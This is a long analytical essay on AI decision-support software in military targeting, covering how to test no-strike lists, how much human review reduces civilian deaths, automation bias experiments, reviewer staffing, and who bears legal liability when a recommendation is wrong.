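A commander can test the exclusions by having staff enter the coordinates of 60 hospitals, clinics and schools, including some new ones, as if they were targets and count how many the system blocks. The addresses should come from local health officials or aid organisations, because addresses from the army's own database would repeat its errors, as happened before the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Staff should then repeat the test from an aircraft with its radio switched off to check whether the exclusions still work without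 a connection.

The commander might hear that the system blocked targeting of 57 of the 60 protected sites, and that the other three were clinics that had opened since the spring, which staff have now added to the list. The commander might also hear that every aircraft carries that morning's list and alerts its crew if they aim inside a listed site's outline. The same briefing might include the emblem recogniser's results, which were 95% of marked ambulances found by day but only 40% at night, and the four blocks that commanders lifted the previous month, each with recorded evidence and an end time.

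These results would justify relying on the blocks for established hospitals and schools, but not treating the rest of the map as clear, because the system missed one site in 20 in the test and all the missed sites were new. At night, crews should not rule out that a vehicle is an ambulance just because no emblem is visible.

If nobody has tested the list, staff should use recent images and local sources to look for protected sites around each target before anyone approves a strike. If the list has not reached an aircraft, its crew should attack only coordinates that a headquarters has just checked, and should not switch to another building because it matches a description. If officers can lift a block without leaving a record, the commander should withdraw that power until the software keeps one. If the target is a person last seen wounded or captured, the attack must wait until someone has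 seen him fighting again.

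## What human review can correct

After a proposed target passes the threshold and the no-strike check, a person approves or rejects it. In the invented city, the system marked 1,800 fighters and 980 civilians at the loose setting. Suppose a reviewer rejects half of the civilians and wrongly rejects 5% of the fighters. That leaves 1,710 fighters and 490 civilians, so 22% of the approved targets are civilians, down from 35% before review.

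If a list has F fighters and C civilians, and the reviewer catches a share d of the civilians and wrongly rejects a share r of the fighters, then

civilian share after review = (1 − d)C / [(1 − d)C + (1 − r)F]

To cut the civilian share to 5% while still rejecting only 5% of the fighters, the reviewer would have to catch about 91% of the civilians.

The number of rejections is a poor measure of how good a review was. This reviewer rejects 580 of the 2,780 names, or 21%, but an officer who rejected the same number at random would leave the civilian share unchanged at 35%.

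### Rereading the file and looking for new evidence

A reviewer who rereads the evidence behind a proposal can catch mistakes that are visible in the file, such as a rolled-up carpet labeled a "missile tube" or a phone that the software attached to the wrong man. But if the file correctly shows that a man changed his phone four times, rereading it will not reveal that he lost two of the phones while fleeing his home.

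The civilians on the reviewer's list are also unusual. The software has already excluded 97,020 of the city's 98,000 civilians, and the remaining 980 are mostly those whose records look most like a fighter's. A reviewer who reads the same records with the same idea of how fighters behave will probably find them suspicious too, so someone who easily recognises ordinary civilians may do much worse with this list.

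Adding a second reader helps only if the two readers make different mistakes. If the second reader catches half of the remaining 490 civilians and wrongly rejects another 5% of the fighters, civilians make up 13% of the final list. If both readers misjudge the same files, the share stays at 22%. With two officers who have the same training and see the same screen, the share is likely to fall between those figures.

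New evidence can do much better. In the earlier example, an independent source left only 49 civilians on the list, or 3%. The drawback is that it also failed to confirm 180 real fighters, twice as many as the reviewer rejected. Similarly, *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites research finding that teams of people and machines gain most on complex, uncertain tasks where the two make different errors.

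The person who gathers the new evidence should not know what the software concluded. If a superior asks an analyst to confirm that a man is a fighter, the analyst may mistake a long bag for a rifle in a blurred image. It is better to ask the analyst what the man is carrying.

Without independent evidence, people tend to judge a proposal by whether it fits their experience. Pfaff warns that this can reinforce their biases. An officer who already believes that young men on motorbikes are fighters will be convinced by a proposal to attack one.

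### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead them to act on wrong advice, such as by approving an attack on a bus that the software has misidentified as a tank. It can also lead them to overlook something the software didn't flag, such as a new school next to a target. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative.

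Civilian experiments give mixed results on automation bias, partly because of who took part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks that resembled their real work, as they did in all four studies that found none. Reviewers in a targeting cell have expertise and a serious task, but they may share the online workers' incentive to finish quickly.

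For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 US Army cadets at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from a nine-country survey that two of the researchers had run in 2022. In each round, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. Then an AI or a human analyst gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

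When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer in about 8% of cases and the public in about 18%, according to a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, knowledge of AI and practice scores. The paper also gives figures of 3.9% and 9.0%, which are lower because they include trials in which the AI was right.

The result is encouraging, but it does not show that officers would catch 92% of a targeting system's errors. Some participants had already given the wrong answer, so they had no reason to switch when the AI agreed with them. Cadets were also right 77% of the time in the practice rounds, while the public was right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Most importantly, participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice. A reviewer in a targeting cell usually sees the software's proposal first, which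 probably makes it harder to form an independent view.

In the same experiment, both groups "rejected" correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is weak evidence of algorithm aversion. Judging by the number of trials, it appears to include people who had already given the right answer and kept it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may have kept their first answer because they were confident in it, not because they distrusted the AI.

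*Black Box Warfare* (2026) comes closer to real targeting. The researchers built a replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The gap was largest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The researchers found no automation bias, but Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

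The study is strong evidence against the assumption that soldiers automatically defer to AI. But willingness to approve is different from the ability to catch errors. A reviewer who distrusts software may reject real targets and civilians at the same rate, which leaves the civilian share of the list unchanged. A reader commenting on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026) also asks whether participants were more careful because they knew they were being studied.

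Neither experiment put participants under a superior who wanted more targets. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures can call for more trust in software than its accuracy warrants, in which case the fault lies with senior leaders and not with a biased operator. The reported 20-second checks on Lavender's proposals fit this description, because the army had reportedly allowed officers to adopt the system's lists, a policy that better training for those officers would not have changed.

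### Explanations and training

In the Israeli experiments, giving participants more detailed information removed the gap between how they responded to AI and human advice. The abstract that Schneier reproduces describes their evaluations as more thoughtful. That would be a benefit, but an explanation can also make people approve more recommendations, whether right or wrong.

Suppose reviewers approve 60% of the names on the invented city's list. The software then starts showing a reason for each proposal, such as that a man changed his phone four times, and reviewers approve 75%. If the increase is the same for fighters and civilians, the army approves 270 more fighters and 147 more civilians, and the approved list is still 35% civilian. The reason is true, but it does not help reviewers tell fighters from civilians, because displaced civilians change phones too.

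A better explanation would include evidence against the proposal. The screen could show that the man began changing phones in the week his district was evacuated, that no source has seen him armed, and that the software has wrongly marked many people with similar records. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that designs work best when they prompt users to check the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

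The West Point results suggest that information about testing can help reviewers decide how much to rely on an adviser. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told it was still being tested. The public barely distinguished between the two. The cadets' education about AI may explain the difference, but the experiment did not test its effect separately.

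Training should include cases in which the software is wrong. Earlier research found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. After 200 correct proposals, a reviewer has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong, so improving the software can make reviewers worse at catching its remaining errors.

### How many reviewers an army needs

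The number of reviewers follows from the number of proposals, the length of each review and the hours a person can concentrate:

reviewers needed = proposals per day × hours per review / review hours per person per day

If each person can do six hours of careful review a day, the results, rounded up, are:

| Time per review | 340 proposals a day | 1,000 proposals a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 2 reviewers | 6 reviewers |
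| 10 minutes | 10 reviewers | 28 reviewers |
| 1 hour | 57 reviewers | 167 reviewers |
| 4 hours | 227 reviewers | 667 reviewers |

The first column uses the average number of targets that American forces struck each day in the first 38 days of the Iran war. The workload would be higher because reviewers also examine the proposals they reject. If they reject 21%, they review about 430 proposals to approve 340. A second, separate review of every target would double the staff needed.

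A reviewer may be able to compare two satellite images of a depot in ten minutes, but can rarely establish in that time whether a man belongs to an armed group, which may take days of observation. An army that wants to attack hundreds of suspected members a day must therefore either employ a very large staff or accept weak checks.

Targets also arrive unevenly. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff's *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence* describes how software could process a satellite's scan of an enemy base in seconds and produce thousands of possible targets. If 1,000 arrive at once, 28 reviewers who spend ten minutes on each need about six hours to review them all. By then, many of the vehicles will have moved, so the staff should review mobile launchers first and buildings later.

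A long queue can also make each review worse. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* cites earlier research that complacency grows when people juggle several tasks, and warns that automating more of the work under pressure can teach operators to rubber-stamp the rest. Its hypothesis that operators' surroundings can predict when their reviews will get worse has not yet been tested. If overload cut the reviewer's catch rate in the invented city from 50% to 20%, civilians would make up 31% of the approved targets, nearly the same share as with no review.

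An army can measure the catch rate, the share of wrongly marked civilians that reviewers reject, by secretly adding files of known civilians to the queue. The files should belong to people whom the software once marked as targets and investigators later cleared, because obvious civilians would make the test too easy. The system must block these files from being used for a strike. If reviewers reject 50 of 100, the true catch rate is probably between 40% and 60%. Staff should repeat the test on busy nights, and if the rate falls, the commander should reduce the number of proposals or add reviewers. Without such a test, the commander should plan as though review removes no civilians.

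### The case for speed

Slow review can also get people killed. Lowrance and colleagues, writing for the US Army War College, expect a war between major armies to produce thousands of targets a day, many of them vehicles that threaten friendly troops. Armies usually plan attacks 24 to 96 hours ahead, but a mobile launcher will probably have moved by then. The side that takes longer to find and strike the other's weapons will lose more soldiers.

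Suppose an enemy launcher fires at a base every ten minutes and each salvo kills two soldiers on average. If the target is the launcher, six soldiers would die on average during a 30-minute check. If there is a 1% chance that the target is a civilian truck with two people inside, attacking immediately would kill 0.02 civilians on average. A reasonable commander would not wait half an hour for slightly more certainty.

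Too little trust does similar harm. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, lists slower target approval among the problems that can follow when troops do not trust a new system. Distrust can also lead to civilian deaths. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

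This argument is much stronger for some targets than for others. A launcher that is firing is an immediate threat, and independent evidence may take only seconds to get, for example if radar traces the rocket back to the same spot. A suspected fighter asleep at home usually poses no threat in the next hour, and a building stays in place. In the invented city, the software picked the people on the list from their records, so the army usually has time to investigate. Allowing as little time to review these people as to review a launcher would endanger many civilians to save only a few soldiers.

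Commanders can also create their own urgency. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Lyngaas that the current American approach is to "sprint as fast as we can with scissors".

### Three approval procedures

At a hearing of Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September 2026, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). One witness argued that an approval button does not show that anyone is in control. The figures for the invented city support this, since a person approved everyone on the approved list and 22% of them are civilians. A procedure gives a person control only if it gives them a way to discover that a proposal is wrong and enough time to act on that discovery.

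An Australian officer writing in The Cove imagines a commander with 90 seconds to decide on a target from an ally's model. The target's score is 0.94, the commander has never met the analysts who prepared it, and the legal adviser has 30 seconds. The officer suggests several procedures for units to try.

In one form of review, the operator reads out the recommendation, its score, the model's name and the source of its data, and the commander acknowledges each one aloud. This could reveal that the model is untested or that the data comes from an unknown source. It does not check whether the target is lawful, and hearing "point nine four" may lead the commander to put too much trust in a poorly calibrated score.

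The legal adviser would also ask five questions:

1. Can we tell that the target is lawful from evidence that does not depend on the AI?
2. Is the expected civilian harm proportionate?
3. Where did the data come from, and is there any reason to doubt them?
4. Do Australia's own rules of engagement allow the strike, whatever the ally's rules permit?
5. What would you ask if you had ten more seconds?

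The first question is the most valuable part of the proposal, because an honest "no" means that the software's output is the army's only evidence. But five questions in 30 seconds leave six seconds for each. The answers can show whether somebody has already gathered independent evidence, but there is no time to gather any.

One proposal would require a second person to approve riskier strikes within a fixed time limit. This helps if the second person looks at different evidence. Otherwise, each approver may rely on the other. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a related worry, that people take less care when they can blame the technology for a mistake. Another proposal would flag targets that come from a recently updated model or from doubtful data. The flag would require more documentation and affect the later review, but it would not stop the strike. The flag should at least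 also require independent evidence.

Israeli lawyers say the Israeli procedure requires more of the commander. He must start with the underlying sensor data, the times of the images and the intercepted communications, then apply his own judgement to matters such as whether unusually vulnerable people are nearby. Tal Mimran, an expert on law and military technology who has taken part in such deliberations, told SIGNAL Media that a team of experts weighs the intelligence, the risks, the military benefit and the legality of the attack.

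As described, this is the most thorough of the three procedures. Checking the image times could catch an out-of-date record, and a team can include somebody who knows the area. But the procedure sets no minimum review time and does not require evidence that the software has not already used. An outsider would need the review times, the number of rejections and the evidence that reviewers consulted to tell whether officers follow the procedure.

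In a proposal hosted by West Point, Lowrance and colleagues would vary the amount of human involvement. The commander sets a tolerance for risk with a dial, and a controller combines that setting with the software's confidence in a target. If both are low, people verify every stage. If both are high, software completes every stage except the last, in which an officer always decides whether to attack.

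The controller uses fuzzy logic, which lets a value belong partly to two categories. In the proposal's example, a risk tolerance of 33 out of 100 counts as half "low" and half "moderate", and a confidence of 66 as half "moderate" and half "high". Four rules therefore apply, each with a weight of 0.25. Each rule sets involvement at minimum (0), moderate (0.5) or maximum (1), and the controller averages them. A result below 0.25 means minimum involvement and one above 0.75 means maximum. If one rule set maximum, two moderate and one minimum, the result would be 0.5, or moderate involvement.

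Letting proposals with high confidence scores skip the intermediate checks directs scarce reviewers to doubtful cases, which makes sense if the scores are reliable. If they are not, the most dangerous errors get the least attention. In the earlier example of an overconfident model, 100 of the 400 proposals with scores above 0.9 were wrong. If those proposals skipped the intermediate checks, only one officer would be able to catch the 100 errors.

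The dial also doesn't show a commander who turns it from 33 to 66 how many more civilians the army will probably attack. The designers could estimate that number using tests from the area and display it next to the dial. They could also send a random share of high-confidence targets through every check to find out whether the scores are reliable. Lowrance and colleagues have not tested the controller and name experiments as the next step. For now, it is better suited to targeting launchers in open country than people in a city.

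### What reviewers never see

Even an excellent reviewer can judge only what appears on the screen. Lowrance and colleagues recommend that analysts also search samples of raw images, without prompts from the software, to find targets it missed. These searches could also reveal an unrecorded clinic or school.

The software's ranking can also hide options. A January 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks distinguishes this from automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. When software has narrowed the options, the commander may not know there were others. For example, if the software shows the ten highest-ranked targets in a town, the commander may never learn that number 11 was an isolated depot whose destruction would have endangered nobody. Staff could add a few lower-ranked options to each list, including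 the one with the least expected civilian harm.

Reviewers who assess targets one at a time also don't see the combined effect of the attacks. Shereshevsky gives the example of a staff that once found 100 lawful targets a year and now has software that finds 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies used to leave many alone because they lacked the means to find or strike them. With the software, an army could destroy much of a city even if reviewers correctly approved each attack as lawful.

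He and the lawyer Yuval Shany have considered stricter rules for AI-supported strikes, such as a presumption that a strike is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed limit, or a rule that reserves such strikes for high-value targets. He acknowledges that "high-value target" would be hard to define, and that an enemy might respond by hiding more of its forces among civilians. Without new law, a commander can set a limit on the civilian harm expected from the whole campaign and have staff add up the estimates each day. When the total approaches the limit, the commander has to decide whether the remaining targets are worth attacking, a decision that someone reviewing a single file cannot make.

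## Who is liable when a recommendation was wrong

Suppose an army kills a man its software flagged, then learns that he was a civilian. Asking who is responsible may raise any of four questions: whether anyone broke the duty to take precautions, whether anyone committed a war crime, whether a superior failed to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime, or whether the state must pay compensation. Each has its own legal test, so a state can owe compensation even when no court could convict anyone.

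### The four tests

The Article 57 duty to take precautions is the easiest of the four to break, because a commander only has to take less care than a reasonable commander would. West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, argues that a commander who relies on AI that distinguishes civilians less well than the available staff has broken the law even if no civilian dies. But Article 85 of Additional Protocol I does not list a failure to verify among the protocol's grave breaches. Armies usually deal with such failures themselves. After the Kunduz hospital strike, the American military disciplined 16 people and prosecuted none.

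A war crime also requires a guilty state of mind. Article 85 of Additional Protocol I applies to someone who "wilfully" attacks civilians and causes death or serious injury. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. Its Article 30 generally requires both intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excuses him if he therefore lacked the required intent or knowledge. For example, an officer who sincerely mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier does not intend to attack civilians.

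Article 32 of the Rome Statute does not require a mistake to be reasonable, although judges are less likely to believe an absurd one. For some offences, American courts-martial require the mistake to be both honest and reasonable. A CENTCOM investigation into a May 2023 strike in Syria found that American forces had misidentified an al-Qaeda target and killed a civilian, Lutfi Hasan Masto, instead, but concluded that the strike was lawful. Much of the evidence is classified, so outsiders cannot judge whether the mistake was reasonable.

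Command responsibility concerns other people's crimes. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I obliges commanders to prevent, stop and report breaches by people under their control, and to start disciplinary or criminal proceedings where appropriate. Under Article 86, a superior is liable if he knew that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, or had information from which he should have concluded this, and did not do everything feasible to prevent or punish it. Article 28 of the Rome Statute covers military commanders who "should have known" about crimes by forces under their effective control.

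Under Article 91, a state that is party to the conflict must pay compensation "if the case demands" for violating the Geneva Conventions or the protocol, and it is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do. Victims usually cannot claim the money directly, so their government has to take up the case. In 1996, after Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, the United States agreed, without accepting legal liability, to pay $61.8 million for the Iranians killed when the *Vincennes* shot down their airliner.

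The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the ICC, so most cases over their strikes would have to go to national courts. The ICC can still try their citizens for crimes on a member's territory, which is why it claims jurisdiction over the war in Gaza.

### Why software cannot be the subordinate

Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) traces modern command responsibility to the 1945 trial of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whose troops had murdered thousands of civilians in the Philippines. An American military commission convicted him of failing to control them. He had not killed anyone himself, but his soldiers' killings were plainly crimes.

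A software mistake may not involve a war crime. Under the customary rule that West quotes, commanders are responsible for "war crimes committed by their subordinates". A prosecutor must prove that a subordinate committed a crime, that the superior knew or had reason to know about it, and that he failed to act. A program cannot be that subordinate, because a war crime requires a wilful act and *War Torts* finds no AI advanced enough to act intentionally or recklessly. If a program wrongly marks a baker as a fighter, its error is not a crime that the commander could prevent or punish.

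The doctrine still applies to the people who use the software. Suppose reviewers know that 35% of the people on the invented city's list are civilians and approve every name without further checks. If a court treats this as a war crime, a superior who knows and does nothing is liable too. But if the reviewers honestly believe that the list is 99% accurate, they commit no crime, and Article 28 does not make the superior liable, however badly he supervises them. He may still have broken the duty to take precautions through his own part in planning the attacks.

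Courts disagree about whether superiors are liable if they never asked what their subordinates were doing. In the Čelebići case, about a prison camp in Bosnia, the appeals judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) held in 2001 that a superior who neglected to find out is liable only if he had information that put him on notice. In 2009, the International Criminal Court chamber in the case of the Congolese militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba read "should have known" as requiring an active effort to find out. A commander who receives no reports about his reviewers is therefore less likely to be liable under the ICTY's test.

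### Three commanders and the same list

Suppose three commanders each order attacks on everyone on the loose list for the invented city, which contains 1,800 fighters and 980 civilians. The first asked the army's test office what share of the names were civilians, and it told him 1%. The second never asked. The third knew that 35% were civilians and ordered the attacks without further checks.

| The commander | Broke the duty to take precautions? | Guilty of attacking civilians? | Is the state responsible? |
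|---|---|---|---|
| Received a false assurance | Probably not, if he had good reason to believe it | No, if he believed it | Probably |
| Never asked | Yes | Probably not, unless he deliberately avoided the answer | Yes |
| Knew the error rate | Yes | Probably under the ICTY's test, uncertain under the ICC's | Yes |

The table leaves out command responsibility because that depends on what the commanders' subordinates did and knew.

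The misled commander's defence depends on whether it was reasonable to rely on the assurance. If the office tested the software in another country or at a stricter threshold, he should have noticed. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, note that a commander's duty to seek information prevents him from relying unreasonably on what subordinates tell him. If investigators later report that 17 of the first 50 people killed were civilians, he can no longer believe the 1% figure, and if he continues he is in the same position as the commander who knew.

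The chief of the test office may be at greater risk of prosecution than the commander. Suppose the chief knew the true figure but reported 1% to save the programme, knowing that the army would attack civilians as a result. Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers people who commit a crime through someone else, even someone innocent, so a court might convict the chief even though the commander committed no crime.

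Lawyers disagree about whether a state breaks the rule of distinction when its forces make an honest and reasonable mistake. That dispute matters less here because the test office is also part of the state, so its false report means the state as a whole did not do everything feasible. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) argues that a state always remains responsible for the effects of autonomous weapons because a commander has to authorise their use. The same reasoning applies more easily to software when an officer approves each of its proposals.

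A commander who never asked has breached the duty to verify. If the question did not occur to him, he was negligent, but neither court would convict him of attacking civilians for that alone, because negligence is not intent. If he suspected a bad answer and told the test office not to send its report, a court could infer that he knew enough. Oddly, under the ICC's rules he can be guilty of his subordinates' crimes because he "should have known" about them, but the same carelessness about his own attack is not a crime.

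Courts would probably disagree about whether the commander who knew is liable. In the Galić case, the ICTY held that "wilfully" includes recklessness, which roughly means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Attacking 2,780 people while aware that a third of them are civilians fits that description well. ICC judges have mostly read Article 30 more narrowly. In 2014, the appeals judges in the case of Thomas Lubanga, another Congolese militia leader, required virtual certainty that the result would follow.

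Whether this commander was virtually certain that he would attack civilians depends on whether the court considers each strike separately or the whole list together. For a randomly chosen name, the chance of attacking a civilian was only 35%. Over the whole list, he could be certain of attacking civilians and could expect to attack about 980 of them. A prosecutor would base the case on the whole list, while the defence would argue from the individual strikes and add that he was always trying to hit fighters.

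Liability can't depend only on the chance of a mistake across the whole campaign. If only 1% of attacks hit a civilian by mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake in 300 attacks is about 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). By that standard, almost anyone who commanded a long air campaign would be a war criminal, with or without AI. It seems better to ask how large the known risk was and what the commander did to reduce it. Sending out a list that is 35% civilian without any checks comes close to accepting civilians as targets, whereas checking every name and still making a few mistakes does not. No court appears to have decided such a case.

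The same disagreement affects the Minab strike. The UN mission's finding that the planners were reckless could support a conviction under the ICTY's reading of "wilfully" but might not satisfy Article 30.

### The responsibility gap

Critics of autonomous weapons argue that AI creates a responsibility gap, where an attack unlawfully kills civilians but no one is criminally liable. Justice in Conflict explains that liability requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, which are hard to prove when a system behaves unpredictably. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) found obstacles to both civil and criminal liability. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on such weapons, says the report found no plausible solution and called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

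Decision-support software leaves a smaller gap in liability than autonomous weapons do, because an officer approves each strike. But a gap can remain if the officer honestly believed the recommendation, the developer built what the army ordered, and the commander had read a test report that looked sound.

Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, rejects criticisms that rest on machines not being human. He compares a weapon's error to that of a soldier who attacks a vehicle because he mistakes it for an enemy tank, which is not a crime either. In Heller's view, an accountability gap matters only if it is "larger than the ones that currently exist when states use only human soldiers". He expects machines to misidentify fewer targets than human soldiers do.

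In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Harvard National Security Journal, 2025), Bo replies that an accountability gap already exists but is not inevitable. She argues that calling a civilian death a mistake can hide a series of avoidable failures. She cites an account by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan in which the staff member who estimates casualties blames pressure from the commander, while the commander blames the information he received. AI adds data labellers, programmers and testers to the chain of people involved. Bo also doubts that anyone can compare human and machine errors, because figures for human errors are lacking and people and software often cause errors together.

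In his answer in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) treats the comparison between autonomous weapons and soldiers as an empirical question. He argues that a state that wants to use an autonomous weapon must show that the weapon would comply with the law at least as well as soldiers in the same situation. He accepts that automation bias exists but considers it a problem only when the AI's recommendations are inaccurate. His answer does not address Bo's argument about accountability.

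Heller is right that honest mistakes already go unpunished, but the result of his test depends on whether one measures the share of strikes that are mistaken or the number. Suppose an army used to make 100 strikes a month and hit a civilian by mistake in 10% of them. With AI it makes 1,000, and the error rate falls to 5%. Mistaken attacks for which nobody is criminally liable have halved as a share of strikes, but their number has risen from 10 a month to 50. His point about automation bias has a similar weakness, because somebody still needs to catch the errors of a system that is right 95% of the time.

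Bo also worries that courts will blame the wrong person. After some aviation accidents, investigators and courts still focused on the pilot even though automated systems had taken over much of the flying. An operator with 20 seconds per target could likewise be blamed in place of the general who set the pace. When she wrote in May 2025, nobody had been on trial for a war crime involving AI targeting. She expects future cases to depend less on direct intent and more on failures to supervise and on which risks people could foresee.

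West thinks the fear of a gap in liability is exaggerated. She would ask whether the commander reasonably understood the system, authorised it for its intended use and within the law, and acted properly when something went wrong. If the answer to any of these is no "and a war crime ensues", she holds the commander liable. This closes less of the gap than it seems to, because it applies only if there was a war crime, which a prosecutor would find hard to prove.

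West's argument is stronger for states. She distinguishes unforeseeable hardware malfunctions from unforeseeable software errors and finds no criminal liability for either without human fault. But she argues that a state that chooses to use AI accepts the risk of software errors and should make reparation for them. This would compensate victims without extending criminal liability to people who were not at fault, but governments would decide whether to pay.

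### The 2026 proposal for "digital subordinates"

Scharf and Bazzy want courts to close the gap by adapting existing law. They reject strict liability, which would allow convictions without proof of a guilty state of mind. Its supporters rely on an ICTY doctrine that made members of a criminal group liable for one another's foreseeable crimes. Scharf and Bazzy object that even this doctrine required foreseeability, that the ICC has never applied it, and that a tribunal in Cambodia refused to. Strict liability would also require a new treaty, and negotiating it could let states weaken the Geneva Conventions.

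One proposed alternative is to treat AI as a "digital subordinate". The duty to train subordinates would become a duty to design, test and update the system properly, and commanders would have to monitor it and be able to stop it. Any punishment would fall on people. A commander would be liable if he should have known that the system would cause unlawful attacks, so a commander who never asked about its errors could be liable.

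Extending command responsibility to an AI system's errors would give commanders a strong reason to ask about the system before relying on it, but it would replace the subordinate's crime with a software error. In effect, judges would be creating a crime of negligent targeting. Article 22 of the Rome Statute forbids extending the definition of a crime by analogy, so the ICC would have difficulty adopting this approach. A state could add such an offence to its own military law without waiting for a treaty.

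The article also proposes treating AI as a "digital co-perpetrator", so that people who knowingly rely on it in ways that make unlawful attacks more likely would be accessories. The proposal draws on the ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader who knowingly contributed to killings in the village of Bogoro by supplying the attackers with weapons, though he did not carry out the killings himself.

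The comparison is flawed because Article 25(3)(d), the rule in Katanga's case, covers contributions to a crime by a group with a common purpose. The fighters at Bogoro meant to attack civilians, but a program has no purpose, and the officers who use it are usually trying to hit fighters. The rule would fit better if officers had agreed to attack people regardless of their status and used software to find them. The rule also requires knowledge, whereas Scharf and Bazzy at one point include people who merely "should have known".

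### Developers, officials and allies

Scharf and Bazzy would extend liability to developers and procurement officers, whom they regard as a kind of commander. Article 28 fits this proposal poorly because it requires effective control over the forces that commit the crime, and a software engineer cannot order a pilot to turn back or punish him afterwards.

Suppliers can be liable as accessories if they know their product is being used to commit crimes. In 1946, a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch and his deputy, who had supplied poison gas to Auschwitz, because it found that they knew the SS was using it to kill people. By the same reasoning, a company seriously risks criminal liability if it keeps supplying updates after learning that an army is using its software to select civilians for attack. A company that sells a flawed system in good faith does not commit a crime. The ICC's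 main rule on accessories is narrower because it requires them to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, and a company's purpose is usually profit.

Victims who sue suppliers face other obstacles. Relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the United States and companies that helped build the *Vincennes*'s combat system. An American appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because the law did not allow such claims over combat. A government can require a supplier by contract to pay for faulty software, but it can't transfer its duties under Article 57 to the supplier.

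If procurement officials buy a system without asking for test results, their carelessness counts as the state's. Convicting the officials of a war crime would require proof that they knew what the system would do. Bo raises the same question of liability about the lawyers who carry out Article 36 reviews.

Intelligence agencies supply much of the data. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains that the Defense Intelligence Agency oversees the main American target databases, but commanders decide what to strike. Target vetting, which is optional, checks the underlying intelligence, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it before attacking Iran. A commander whose staff vetted a record and got a wrong answer resembles the one who received a false assurance, while a commander whose staff skipped vetting is closer to the one who never asked.

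A fault in the data does not excuse the people who used it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI sped up decisions based on the faulty intelligence behind the Minab strike and left fewer chances to verify that intelligence. If so, the agency that kept the intelligence record and the headquarters that set the pace of targeting could both be at fault.

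Allies are each responsible for their own part. Suppose an ally supplies 500 names and the army attacks the people on the list. The army planned and decided on the attacks, so its commanders have to verify the names. If the ally will not disclose its error rate, the commanders should treat the names only as leads. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, the ally is also responsible if it knew the circumstances that made the attacks unlawful. Lawyers disagree about whether it must also have intended to assist the unlawful act. If the ally learns that the army is attacking everyone on the list without checking the names, it should stop sending more.

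### What an investigator needs

Scharf and Bazzy warn that a system may have changed by the time investigators examine it, so that they cannot reconstruct how it worked when the strike took place. For every strike that began with an AI recommendation, the army should therefore keep:

- the model version, a frozen copy of the model and the data it received, so that investigators can run the case again and find out whether the model or the data was wrong
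- the score, the threshold at the time and the name of whoever last changed it
- the date of each observation behind the proposal
- what the reviewer saw, how long the review took and the reviewer's grounds for approval, written before the strike
- the test results that the commander had received or requested, with dates

The three commanders gave the same order and attacked the same people. They differ in what they asked and were told about the test results, so an investigator has to find that out. If the army keeps no records of those exchanges, a commander who knew the error rate can falsely claim that he was misled, and one who was misled cannot prove it.

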